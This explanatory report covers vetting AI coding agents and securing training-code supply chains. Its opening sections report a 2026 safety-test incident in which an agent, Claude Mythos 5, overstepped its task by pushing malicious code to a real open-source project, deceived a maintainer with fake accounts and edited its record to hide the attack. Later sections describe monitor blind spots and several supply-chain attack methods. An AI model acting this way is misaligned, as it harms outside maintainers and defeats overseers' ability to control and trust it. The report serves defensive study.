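AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. An engineer might ask an agent to speed up a data loader and return later to a finished pull request. Agents also send changes to public projects, whose maintainers may not know which model wrote the code or who was running it. Companies and maintainers have to decide how much to trust agents, and an incident in July 2026 suggests they should be cautious.

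### A malicious pull request during a safety test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could break into simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models, including 43 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers, made several fake accounts and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. When someone questioned the pull request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it.

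AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In August, AISI said it had found no evidence of real-world harm, but by October, AISI (2026) was stating outright that there had been none.

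The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 is available only by invitation in any case, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Some prompts also contained a mistake that made the challenge look impossible within the rules. The mistake explains only part of what happened, because in some runs the agent overstepped despite having the instructions it needed. It had no instructions for or against deceiving people.

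Mythos 5 was an outside contributor to the targeted project but closer to an insider for AISI, which had given it the internet access it misused.

The fake accounts resemble Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, who pressured XZ's maintainer. But Jia Tan did useful work for more than two years before adding a backdoor, while the agents' activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. In that respect it was more like the clumsy approaches to the OpenJS Foundation. A more patient agent would be harder to catch, and AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

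### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model.

An agent on a long task regularly condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model carry on while another program faked the internet's responses. Separately, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm anyone.

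With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 31%. Developers would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where it might have more effect.

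Many of the model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was fake were poor. In 90% of its answers, it cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although 2026 was the actual year. Every bad argument the researchers catalogued supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too heavily, but they couldn't check because they lacked the necessary information about Mythos 5's training.

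Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether other models would attack outsiders.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
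| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's result of zero is not very reassuring, because the model mostly held back when an attack looked too difficult. In the replay, where an attack was already under way, both GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 frequently continued it. The replay used a looser measure that also counted preparations, but a model that passes one test can still do badly on a similar one.

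Opus 5.5 did well on both. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the models had improved or just become better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might behave better when the targets are real, because in 89% of runs it wrote, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated.

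Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76% of its internal traffic, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. At that rate, an agent would treat about 76 of every 10,000 real tasks as possibly simulated.

### Which parts of human vetting carry over

Martin and Mercer find that none of the usual checks on job applicants, such as identity documents, criminal records and work history, applies directly to an AI system. The closest thing to a CV is a model card, in which the developer describes a model's purpose and test results. Like a CV, it comes from an interested party. They suggest that a body such as AISI could one day keep something like criminal records for AI systems, and the July incident would be an obvious early entry.

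A person who plants a backdoor risks prison and the end of their career, but an AI agent has no legal identity or career to lose, so threats of punishment can influence only the people who build and run it. Martin and Mercer note that there is no agreement on who should answer for an agent's actions.

Copies of a model also share its flaws. If one engineer in a team of 20 turns hostile, the other 19 may notice, but if a company runs 20 copies of a model with a backdoor, all 20 have it. Shared flaws also weaken two-person review. Suppose each reviewer misses one malicious change in ten. Two reviewers who make unrelated mistakes will both miss only one in a hundred, but two copies of the same model may miss the same changes, leaving the rate close to one in ten. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check each other. This should help, although they may have learned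 from much of the same text and share some weaknesses.

On the other hand, a company can test an agent far more thoroughly than a person. Even the strictest employee checks in the SL5 draft happen only every 13 months, whereas a company could retest its agents every night. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 simulated runs. If real tasks were like those runs, its true rate would probably be below 1%. That still allows up to 10 attempts in every 1,000 tasks, so a company that relies heavily on agents would need many more tests. Ordinary tasks would probably lead to fewer attempts than these scenarios, which the researchers designed to provoke attacks.

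Tests are most useful when they resemble the agent's actual job. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants in a mock AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. The result is encouraging for that kind of work but is weak evidence of how an agent would behave in a frustrating hacking challenge. In Apollo Research's memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial tests that match each use, followed by continuous monitoring that can block harmful actions. They also recommend defining in advance which behaviours disqualify a model from access. This advice suits AI companies as well as government agencies.

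A new version of a model should have to pass the tests again. The rate in the simulated challenges fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, but another upgrade could just as easily make conduct worse.

Companies can also record everything an agent does, which a person would find intolerable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how useful such records can be. After Claude models broke into outside systems during other tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found no further incidents as serious as the four already known.

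But an earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of those four, so Anthropic found the January 2026 incident only in August. Logs help only if someone searches the right part of them. Using Claude to look for misconduct by Claude also risks a shared blind spot. Järviniemi and colleagues add that Anthropic's own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of these incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Monitors should therefore check an agent's actions as well as its explanation of them.

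### Open-source rules on AI-written code

A volunteer project can't test the models that strangers use, so most projects' rules apply to the people who submit code. Some ban AI-written contributions. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, did so in April 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. A month later NetBSD, another operating system, began presuming that AI-written code was legally tainted and requiring written approval from its core team. QEMU, which runs virtual machines, started declining such code in June 2025 because contributors may be unable to certify that they have the right to submit it.

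Other projects allow AI contributions if a person takes responsibility for them. Under Fedora's October 2025 policy, contributors are accountable for everything they submit and should disclose significant AI help. AI may assist Fedora's reviewers but may not make the final decision on a contribution. By early 2026, the Linux kernel project was asking contributors in its documentation to name the AI tool and model version in an "Assisted-by" line. Only a human may add the sign-off. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, requires contributors to read AI-written code before requesting review and to be able to answer questions about it. It also forbids agents from acting in its online spaces without human approval.

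| Approach | Examples | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Gentoo, QEMU | Fewer legal doubts and less low-quality code | Contributors can conceal AI use |
| Prior approval | NetBSD | Allows exceptions | Also depends on honesty |
| Disclosure and a responsible human | Fedora, Linux | Creates a record of AI use | The human may not read the code carefully |
| Human review before submission | LLVM | Saves maintainers' time | Hard to verify |

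None of these rules would stop a determined attacker. Maintainers can't reliably tell AI-written code from human code, and an agent that makes fake accounts to deceive a maintainer won't follow a disclosure rule. A ban can also be narrower than it sounds. Gentoo's ban covers only contributions to Gentoo itself, so Gentoo can still package software that other projects wrote with AI.

Disclosing which AI model helped write a change is useful for security. If researchers discovered that one model version tended to insert a particular weakness, the kernel's maintainers could search for that version's name and check the changes it helped write first. A project that bans AI could not search this way, because contributors who broke the ban would have hidden their AI use.

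Requiring a responsible human is probably the most valuable rule, provided that the person has time to do the job. If an agent opens 200 pull requests a day, someone working eight hours has less than two and a half minutes for each. Limiting the number of open pull requests per person would make the rule more realistic and reduce the burden on reviewers, as Vouch is also meant to do.

### A procedure for agents

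Suppose an engineer, Ben, asks an agent to fix a script that removes duplicate documents from training data. The company should give the agent its own identity for this task instead of letting it use Ben's login. The identity records the model version, the instructions and Ben's name, so investigators can distinguish Ben's actions from the agent's. The identity should expire when the task ends. In AISI's test, one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

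For four hours, the agent can read one repository and write to one branch, a separate working copy of the code. It can't reach the checkpoints, open accounts on other websites or contact anyone outside the company. If it needs a new software package, it asks for that package instead of getting general internet access. Martin and Mercer warn that an agent might persuade a manager to expand its access by claiming that it can't otherwise do its job. Someone other than Ben should therefore decide on such requests, and any extra access should expire with the rest.

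Ben reads the finished change, runs the tests and submits it under both names. He is as responsible for it as if he had written it, so his approval can't count as the second person's. Otherwise, an engineer could get around two-person review by having an agent write the code and then approving it himself. A second engineer has to approve the change. The agent can't, and neither can another copy of the same model, a closely related model or any other agent working for Ben.

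Like employees, the agent can't edit the log of its own actions. Certain actions, such as creating an account or trying to change the log, automatically stop the task. Because the fault may be in the model, the company should also suspend similar permissions for every other copy of it until someone has investigated.

These rules would have blocked the July attack early, since the agent couldn't have opened a GitHub account. They would do less against a subtle flaw in the deduplication script that both Ben and his colleague overlooked.

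A public project can't restrict an agent that a stranger is running, but it can count approvals only from established maintainers. Fake accounts could still complain, as they did on XZ's mailing list, but they couldn't approve anything.

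## Reviewing changes to training code

Under two-person review, even someone who has earned a project's trust can't change its code alone. The rule is easy to weaken, because the project has to decide who counts as the second person, what their approval covers and what happens when nobody is available to review.

### From proposal to merge

Suppose Maya wants to fix the script that loads training data. She edits a copy of the code on her own branch and opens a pull request. Automated tests run, and the review page shows which lines she removed and added. Leo, who knows that part of the code, reads the change, asks about anything unclear and approves it. Maya can then merge it into the main branch, the official version that everyone else uses.

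If Leo approves Maya's pull request and she then edits the code, his approval has to lapse. Otherwise she could get approval for a harmless two-line fix, add a third line and merge all three. Leo could cheat too, by adding a commit to Maya's pull request and then approving it, hoping she merges it without looking again. *Requirements Mapping* lists GitHub settings that deal with both problems. One cancels old approvals when new commits arrive, and another requires the latest push to be approved by someone other than the person who made it.

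The main branch also needs protection against rewritten history. Git, the tool most projects use to record changes, lets people replace old commits and upload the result with a "force push". This is useful for cleaning up a private branch, but on the main branch it would let one person swap a reviewed commit for an unreviewed one. Branch protection can block force pushes, so any correction has to be a new commit.

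If a training run crashes at 3 a.m., an engineer may need to change the code while nobody is awake to approve the fix. The system should limit the override to one change, ask for a reason and alert another maintainer immediately. A log that the engineer can't edit should record their name, the exact commit, the time and the rule they overrode. Someone else should review the change the next morning. In ordinary software, a reviewer who finds a problem can usually undo the change, but by then a model may have trained with the bad code for six hours. The team should therefore keep the last checkpoint from before the override until the review is over.

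### What SLSA requires

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a graded standard for protecting source code and builds. SLSA's *Source*, part of version 1.2, sets out four levels for source code.

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system |
| 2 | Preserve the full history, block force pushes and record who changed what |
| 3 | Enforce the organisation's own rules automatically on protected branches |
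| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change before it reaches a protected branch |

At level 4, the person who uploads a change can be one of its two required approvers. If that person is the attacker, only one honest person reviews the change. A project that wants two honest reviewers must require two approvals besides the uploader's.

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI agent's approval doesn't count. However, an organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates dependencies, from review. No single person should be able to influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent that follows its user's instructions would be hard to fit into that definition.

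An approval applies to only one branch, so code that two people approved for an experimental branch needs another review before it moves to the main one. If someone switches a rule off, the record of continuous enforcement restarts from a later change. An emergency merge with no second approval would therefore interrupt a level 4 record, even if someone reviewed it the next day. A SLSA level also doesn't cover code added before the project reached it. If XZ had reached level 4 the day after Jia Tan added the hidden test files, it would still have contained them.

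### The "hypocrite commits" experiment

These rules ensure that a second person approves each change, but not that the person will notice a deliberate flaw. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent patches to Linux kernel maintainers under false names to test whether reviewers would catch such flaws. Each patch, which they called a "hypocrite commit", appeared to fix a small problem, but they had designed it to introduce a use-after-free bug, in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. They looked for places in the kernel where the conditions for such a bug were almost all present, so that a small, reasonable-looking change would supply the rest.

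The researchers reported testing three flawed patches. They planned to wait until a maintainer approved a patch by email, then point out the flaw and offer a correct version, so that no bad code would reach the kernel. Their paper presented the method as feasible. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which investigated in 2021, found that maintainers had rejected or ignored every invalid patch. They had accepted one patch, but it was valid because the researchers had misunderstood the driver code they were trying to break.

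Three patches are too few to settle the question. Even if maintainers missed 60% of such flaws, they would catch three in a row about 6% of the time. Ignoring a patch also isn't really the same as catching its flaw.

The experiment became known mainly for the ethical objections to it. The maintainers, some of them volunteers, had not agreed to take part, and the researchers took up their time and abused their trust. The researchers replied that they were studying a real weakness and had made sure no bugs were merged. Warning the maintainers might also have made them unusually careful. The university's ethics board decided that the study was not research on human subjects, but the researchers had asked it only after the experiment.

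In April 2021, another member of the group submitted some patches of little value to the kernel. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected a second experiment, stopped accepting contributions from the university and proposed reverting its earlier ones. The group said the new patches came from a bug-finding tool and were unrelated to the earlier study. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

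Kernel developers then re-examined 435 earlier commits from the university. They found 39 that still needed fixing and 25 that later commits had already fixed. These 64 commits, about 15% of the total, seem to have contained honest mistakes that got past review. If so, they are better evidence of how well ordinary review works than the three fake patches are.

An AI company could run a similar test on its own code with far fewer ethical problems. Staff would know that such tests happen but not when, and someone outside the team would block each planted flaw before it could be merged.

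### How often reviewers catch planted flaws

No good public figure appears to exist yet for how often human reviewers catch deliberate flaws in real projects. The nearest recent measurement concerns permission prompts, where an AI agent asks a user to approve a command. According to Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), which relays figures from Anthropic, human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated check caught 89%. People probably read a code change more carefully than a prompt that interrupts their work, but perhaps not much more carefully when they are busy. Customers have told Anthropic that many pull requests get "skims rather than deep reads", according to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026).

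*CyberDual* (2026) tested AI reviewers more thoroughly. AI attackers planted flaws among ordinary maintenance changes, and three AI reviewers tried to remove them. A separate program then ran the same attack on the reviewed code to see whether it still worked. Anthropic's Claude Code caught 85% of the attacks with the Sonnet 5 model and 88% with Opus 4.8. OpenAI's Codex caught 91% with GPT-6-Sol. The reviewers tended to miss attacks when they did not read the planted lines or did not run the changed code, and the projects' own tests did not help.

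Spreading an attack over several pull requests makes it harder to spot. *PRWeaver* (2026) mixed the pieces of an attack with harmless changes. As the number of harmless changes grew, Claude Code's detection rate fell from 71% to 60% when it reviewed one pull request at a time, and from 67% to 22% when it reviewed the whole batch at once. The test used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and current models would probably do better. But an insider can spread an attack over months, with far more harmless work in between.

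Testing can find some backdoors without anyone reading the code. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes Lily, a tool that feeds a program large amounts of unusual input and looks for suspicious behaviour. Lily detected backdoors in 90% of 260 runs on newly changed code and 83% of 1,000 runs on finished releases. Its success depended on good test setups, and it detected backdoors in only 39% of one program's release runs. Lily would also be hard to apply to a data filter that keeps the wrong documents, because the program would behave normally.

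Companies are turning to AI reviewers largely because people can't keep up with the volume of code changes. Anthropic (2026) says it merged about 2,500 a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September. At ten minutes each, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours, or a full day's work for 625 people.

The team behind Claude Code has AI agents review every pull request, and a classifier determines whether zero, one or two people must also approve it. Changes to some files always need a person's approval. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that from June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled while the share that the team had to revert fell by over 40%. This is good evidence that the process catches ordinary bugs, but little evidence about whether it catches sabotage, because nobody reverts a flaw they haven't noticed.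 Developers can also roll back Claude Code quickly, unlike a model that has finished training.

### When the second reviewer adds little

Suppose two reviewers each catch a disguised flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), which isn't much protection against a single flaw. But the XZ attack involved eight malicious commits, and an attacker who needed to get eight flaws past both reviewers would succeed only about 0.3% of the time (0.49⁸).

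This assumes that catching one flaw ends the attack. If reviewers treat each flaw they catch as an honest mistake and let the contributor continue, an attacker who needs only one of eight flaws to work will succeed more than 99% of the time. Reviewers should therefore record the serious flaws they reject, and recheck the contributor's earlier work if a pattern appears.

The reviewers might also be unable to recognise the same kinds of flaw. Suppose this is true of 60% of flaws, and each reviewer independently catches 75% of the rest. Each still catches 30% overall, but both now miss 62.5% of flaws. If the attacker controls one of the two reviewers, that person's approval provides no assurance.

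| Reviewers | One flaw passes | All eight pass |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 5.8% |
| Two, with unrelated mistakes | 49% | 0.3% |
| Two, with a shared blind spot | 62.5% | 2.3% |
| Two, but the attacker controls one | 70% | 5.8% |
| Two, and the attacker controls both | 100% | 100% |

An attacker who knew what kind of flaw review tends to miss would use only that kind, and so would succeed more often than the third row suggests.

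AI reviewers seem to share blind spots. In *CyberDual*, 28 attacks got past all three reviewers. If the reviewers' mistakes had been unrelated, all three would have missed the same attack only about 0.16% of the time, so it would have taken roughly 17,000 attacks to produce 28 such cases.

A different model can still catch bugs that the first reviewer missed. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) checked 51 cases where a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. The data come from one developer's own logs, and the developer may have asked for a second opinion mainly on difficult changes.

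One reviewer can also end up controlling another by accident. Bashi AI, a financial technology start-up, required someone other than the author to approve each change. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined 263 merges made under this rule. For 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from a coding agent using the technical lead's account, and GitHub showed the approval as the lead's own. The records can't show whether the lead or the agent made the decision. Agents also helped write most of the company's code, so they may have reviewed some changes they had helped write.

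Even an agent with its own account can undermine the rule. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the required number, and recommends requiring approval from code owners, the people responsible for particular files. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, which describes a tool for setting approval rules, notes that the author can count towards the number of people a policy requires, so a policy that requires one person may involve only the author. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *This Week in Source Control* that Gerrit, another code review system, now labels AI votes and by default denies AI permission to review.

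### A name on a commit proves little

Reviewers often look at who wrote a change before deciding how closely to read it. But Git users can type any author name and email address, and GitHub uses those details to link a commit to a profile (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025). The date is just as easy to fake. *GitHub Commit Autopsy* demonstrates this kind of forgery with a commit that carries the name of a well-known technology executive.

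PolinRider, a campaign linked to North Korea, took advantage of this in 2026. The attackers hijacked developers' GitHub accounts and added malicious code to projects the developers already owned. A script rewrote the latest commit, kept its original date and force-pushed the result. Smith, in *Malware Modified Your Git Commits?*, adds that a rewritten commit can also keep its familiar author details. Anyone who looked at the project's history would have seen what looked like an old change by a trusted person.

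On 23 June, for example, the attackers took over an account called Xpos587 and altered several projects within minutes. The visible history showed no commit that day because they had reused one from 3 May, according to OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Jumps the Fence to Go, Packagist, npm, PyPI*. Investigators had to rely on GitHub's separate record of repository activity.

OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider DPRK Attack Expands Across GitHub* (2026) counted 675 affected repositories in March and 1,951 in April. By late November the total had passed 7,600, according to The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026). The attackers had also begun hiding code in Python files, including one that configures a project's tests. Most AI training code is written in Python, so the campaign is now more relevant to AI developers.

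Blocking force pushes would have stopped this method, unless the attacker could use the stolen account to turn the block off. Two-person review would have helped too, but about 930 of the 1,047 owners counted in April were individuals, many of whom probably had no second person to review their changes. A developer who had recorded the original commit's hash could also have spotted the swap.

GitHub has started testing a permanent record of which account pushed each commit. GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) also describes an optional rule that blocks a push if the committer's email address doesn't belong to the account that pushed it. The rule would stop someone with a minor account from posing as a maintainer. It would have done little against PolinRider, because the attackers used the owners' real accounts.

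### What ordinary review misses in AI work

PolinRider often hid its code in configuration files, which reviewers tend to skim. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants at an industry meeting had a similar worry about build scripts, "where everyone has blind spots". AI projects have more of these places that reviewers neglect, and some changes never reach a pull request.

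Researchers often launch experiments from code that they haven't merged. SLSA's guarantees don't cover this code, because it sits on an unprotected branch. Requiring approval for every experiment would slow research badly, and most results are never used. The danger comes when an experiment's output ends up in a production model, for example when a team merges a specialised copy into its flagship. Tampering with research runs can also do damage when no product is affected, as in the alleged sabotage at ByteDance. The system that launches jobs should therefore automatically record the exact commit and settings for every run, since there are too many for people to log by hand. Anthropic's automated tests fetch the code about 25 million times a day, not counting research jobs, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*.

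A configuration file might set the learning rate, the mix of training data and the checkpoint to start from. Changing a dataset's share of the mix from 0.02 to 0.20 is a small edit, but it makes that share ten times as large. The final settings may also come from several files plus options typed at launch, so a second person should approve the combined settings that the run will use.

Reward and grading code needs especially close review because reinforcement learning trains the model to do whatever that code rewards. For example, a grader for programming tasks might give full marks whenever it crashes. An engineer might have written it that way so that a faulty test wouldn't penalise the model, or a saboteur might have done so to damage training. Either way, the model could learn to crash the grader instead of solving the problem. Reviewers should test the grader with a few wrong answers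 as well as read its code.

Researchers often analyze data in notebooks, which mix code, charts and notes in one file. A researcher can run the sections in any order, or edit one after running it, so the saved file may not match what the researcher ran. That is fine for exploring an idea. But before a notebook is used to select training data or produce test results that inform a release decision, someone should turn it into an ordinary script that others can review and rerun.

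Finally, an engineer may edit a file directly on the computing cluster during a run. The repository still shows the reviewed version, but the run uses the edited one. Jobs should run from a read-only copy of a recorded commit, and any direct edit should go through the emergency procedure.

The delays in this table are rough guesses.

| Change | Second approver? | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiment on unmerged code | No, but record the commit and settings | None |
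| Run whose weights or data may reach a released model | Yes, for the exact commit and combined settings | An hour or two |
| Reward or grading code for such a run | Yes, from someone who didn't write it | Up to a day |
| Notebook used only for analysis | No | None |
| Notebook that selects data or supports a release | Yes, after conversion to a script | A day or two |
| Direct edit on the cluster | Yes, or the next morning in an emergency | Minutes in an emergency |

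Suppose a team launches 100 runs a day and each review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 25 hours a day, about three people's full-time work. If only five of the runs could affect a released model, reviewing those would take an hour and a quarter. The team would also have to stop anyone from quietly releasing a checkpoint from one of the other 95, so the release system should reject any checkpoint whose run lacks a second approval.

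## Checking dependencies, builds and signatures

A training team could review every line its own staff write and still run an attacker's code, because most of the software in a training run comes from outside the team. When an outside library changes, the team often sees only a new version number.

### How outside software gets into a training run

When an engineer installs a library for loading data, an installer such as Python's pip downloads it from PyPI, along with the libraries it needs and the ones those need. The engineer may receive forty packages after choosing one. Some packages also run code during installation. An npm package, for example, can include a "preinstall" script that runs before the installation has finished, and so before anyone has tested the installed code.

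Teams often put the installed software in a container, a bundle that holds the libraries and most of an operating system, so that every machine in the cluster runs the same versions. A bad library in the container therefore reaches every machine at once.

Attackers can also get in through build servers, which run automated workflows to test code, compile it and publish releases when someone changes a repository. GitHub's service for this is GitHub Actions. Workflows also download outside tools and often hold the passwords for publishing a release, so an attacker who compromises a workflow may not need to gain a maintainer's trust.

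Outside code usually has the same access as the job that runs it. On a training cluster, that access could let it copy cloud passwords, change data or overwrite a checkpoint.

### Three attacks on AI software

In December 2022 an attacker targeted PyTorch, the library that the K2 Team later used to train its models. PyTorch publishes "nightly" builds of its newest features, which needed a package called torchtriton that PyTorch kept on its own server. The attacker registered the same name on PyPI, and pip installed the PyPI version by default. In a notice quoted by SecurityWeek, PyTorch told anyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux through pip between 25 and 30 December to uninstall it. The stable releases were safe. PyTorch then renamed the package and put a dummy package under the new name on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack.

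In December 2024, an attacker compromised Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library, through an automated workflow. According to *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*, the workflow ran on outsiders' pull requests and had permission to make changes. The attacker injected a command into it to tamper with the project's build cache, which stores files to speed up later builds. The next official release included the altered files. Nobody had to approve the attacker's pull request, so careful code review would not have prevented the attack.

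According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), version 8.3.41 was on PyPI for about 12 hours from the evening of 4 December, and version 8.3.42 for an hour the next day. On 7 December the attacker returned with two more bad versions, one of which stayed up for about eight hours. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker uploaded this second pair directly, using an old publishing password that the project had never cancelled.

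LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. In March 2026 attackers reached it through Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's build server downloaded the newest version of Trivy automatically and ran a compromised version during a routine scan. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes two other mistakes that made this serious. Every step of the build shared one environment, and the passwords for publishing releases were stored there permanently, so the scanner had access to passwords it didn't need.

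On 24 March the attackers used the stolen access to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 straight to PyPI. Both versions searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a website whose address resembled LiteLLM's. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that other packages, including AI agent frameworks, could have installed the bad versions automatically, so some victims may not have known they were using LiteLLM. People who used LiteLLM's official container were safe because it specified exact versions of its dependencies.

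It's unclear how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM says they were up for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. The security company Integrity360 says researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48 and PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38, which would make it about three hours. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 that day to check, and it's safer to assume the longer window.

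As with XZ, the attackers' own code led to the attack's discovery. Integrity360 says the malware accidentally kept launching copies of itself until it crashed FutureSearch's system. LiteLLM then compared its previous 20 PyPI releases with the matching commits and found no tampering.

There is no public evidence that any of these attacks altered a model. But the LiteLLM attackers were collecting cloud keys, and a key with write access to checkpoint storage would be very useful for altering a model.

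### A signed build, step by step

In all three cases, the file people installed did not match the code the project's maintainers had published. Provenance, a checkable record of where a file came from and how it was made, is meant to expose such mismatches. Suppose a project called Fastload is releasing version 2.4.

1. The release workflow identifies the source code by its commit hash.
2. A build service starts a fresh, isolated machine, fetches that exact commit and builds the package. It deletes the machine afterwards, so nothing carries over to the next build.
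3. The build service writes a statement that lists the package's hash, the commit, the build instructions and the hashes of the dependencies. The service should write this itself, because Fastload's own scripts could lie.
4. The service signs the statement and adds the signature to a public log.
5. When someone installs Fastload, their installer checks that the file's hash matches the statement, that the signature is valid and that it comes from Fastload's own repository and workflow.

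The last part of step 5 is easy to forget. The installer has to know which repository to expect, because an attacker can build a malicious package in their own repository and get a valid statement about it.

Many projects use Sigstore, a free signing system, for the fourth step. Older systems, including the one used to sign XZ's releases, rely on a secret key that a maintainer keeps for years and could lose or have stolen. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an existing account, or a workflow proves which repository it belongs to. Sigstore then ties a temporary key to that identity, and the signer uses the key once and discards it. Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, adds that anyone can audit the signatures in Sigstore's log, Rekor. Maintainers can check the log for releases they didn't make, which would show that something is wrong.

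PyPI and npm also offer "trusted publishing", which uses the same kind of identity check for uploads. The registry accepts releases from one named workflow and gives it a short-lived password. LiteLLM began moving to trusted publishing after the attack.

SLSA grades builds separately from source code.

| Build level | What it requires | What it mainly prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
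| 1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted build service that produces and signs the record | Changes to the package after the build |
| 3 | Builds that can't influence each other, and signing keys that the project's own build steps can't reach | Tampering during the build |

None of these build levels requires anyone to review the source code. SLSA covers code review in its source levels. A project could reach build level 3 while one person writes and merges all the code.

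The Ultralytics attack shows both the value and the limits of provenance. The first two bad releases had valid provenance because the project's real workflow had built them. That provenance still helped investigators see that the attacker had interfered with the source or the build, rather than simply stolen an upload password. The second two had no provenance and no matching activity in the repository. An installer that expected provenance from Ultralytics could have refused them, but PyPI said at the time that tools had yet to adopt such checks.

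### Malicious packages with valid provenance

In 2026 attackers repeatedly published malicious packages that passed these checks. On 11 May they released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of web development tools, in six minutes. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), they used a poisoned cache and a workflow that ran on outsiders' pull requests, as in the Ultralytics attack 17 months earlier. They also extracted a publishing credential while the workflow was running. Walton's *Mini Shai Hulud* (2026) reports that the same campaign affected packages from the AI company Mistral.

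VentureBeat reports that every bad TanStack version carried valid provenance at SLSA build level 3. That level requires that one build not be able to poison a cache that another build uses, so the label probably overstated how isolated TanStack's builds were. Someone who installs a package sees the label but can't easily inspect the build service behind it.

On 4 August attackers compromised keyv, a widely used JavaScript storage library, without relying on a weakness in the build. They took over a maintainer's GitHub account, added malicious files to the main branch and immediately published a release. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the security company Aikido as saying that the release had "valid provenance signed by GitHub Actions". The provenance was accurate, because GitHub had built the package from keyv's official repository.

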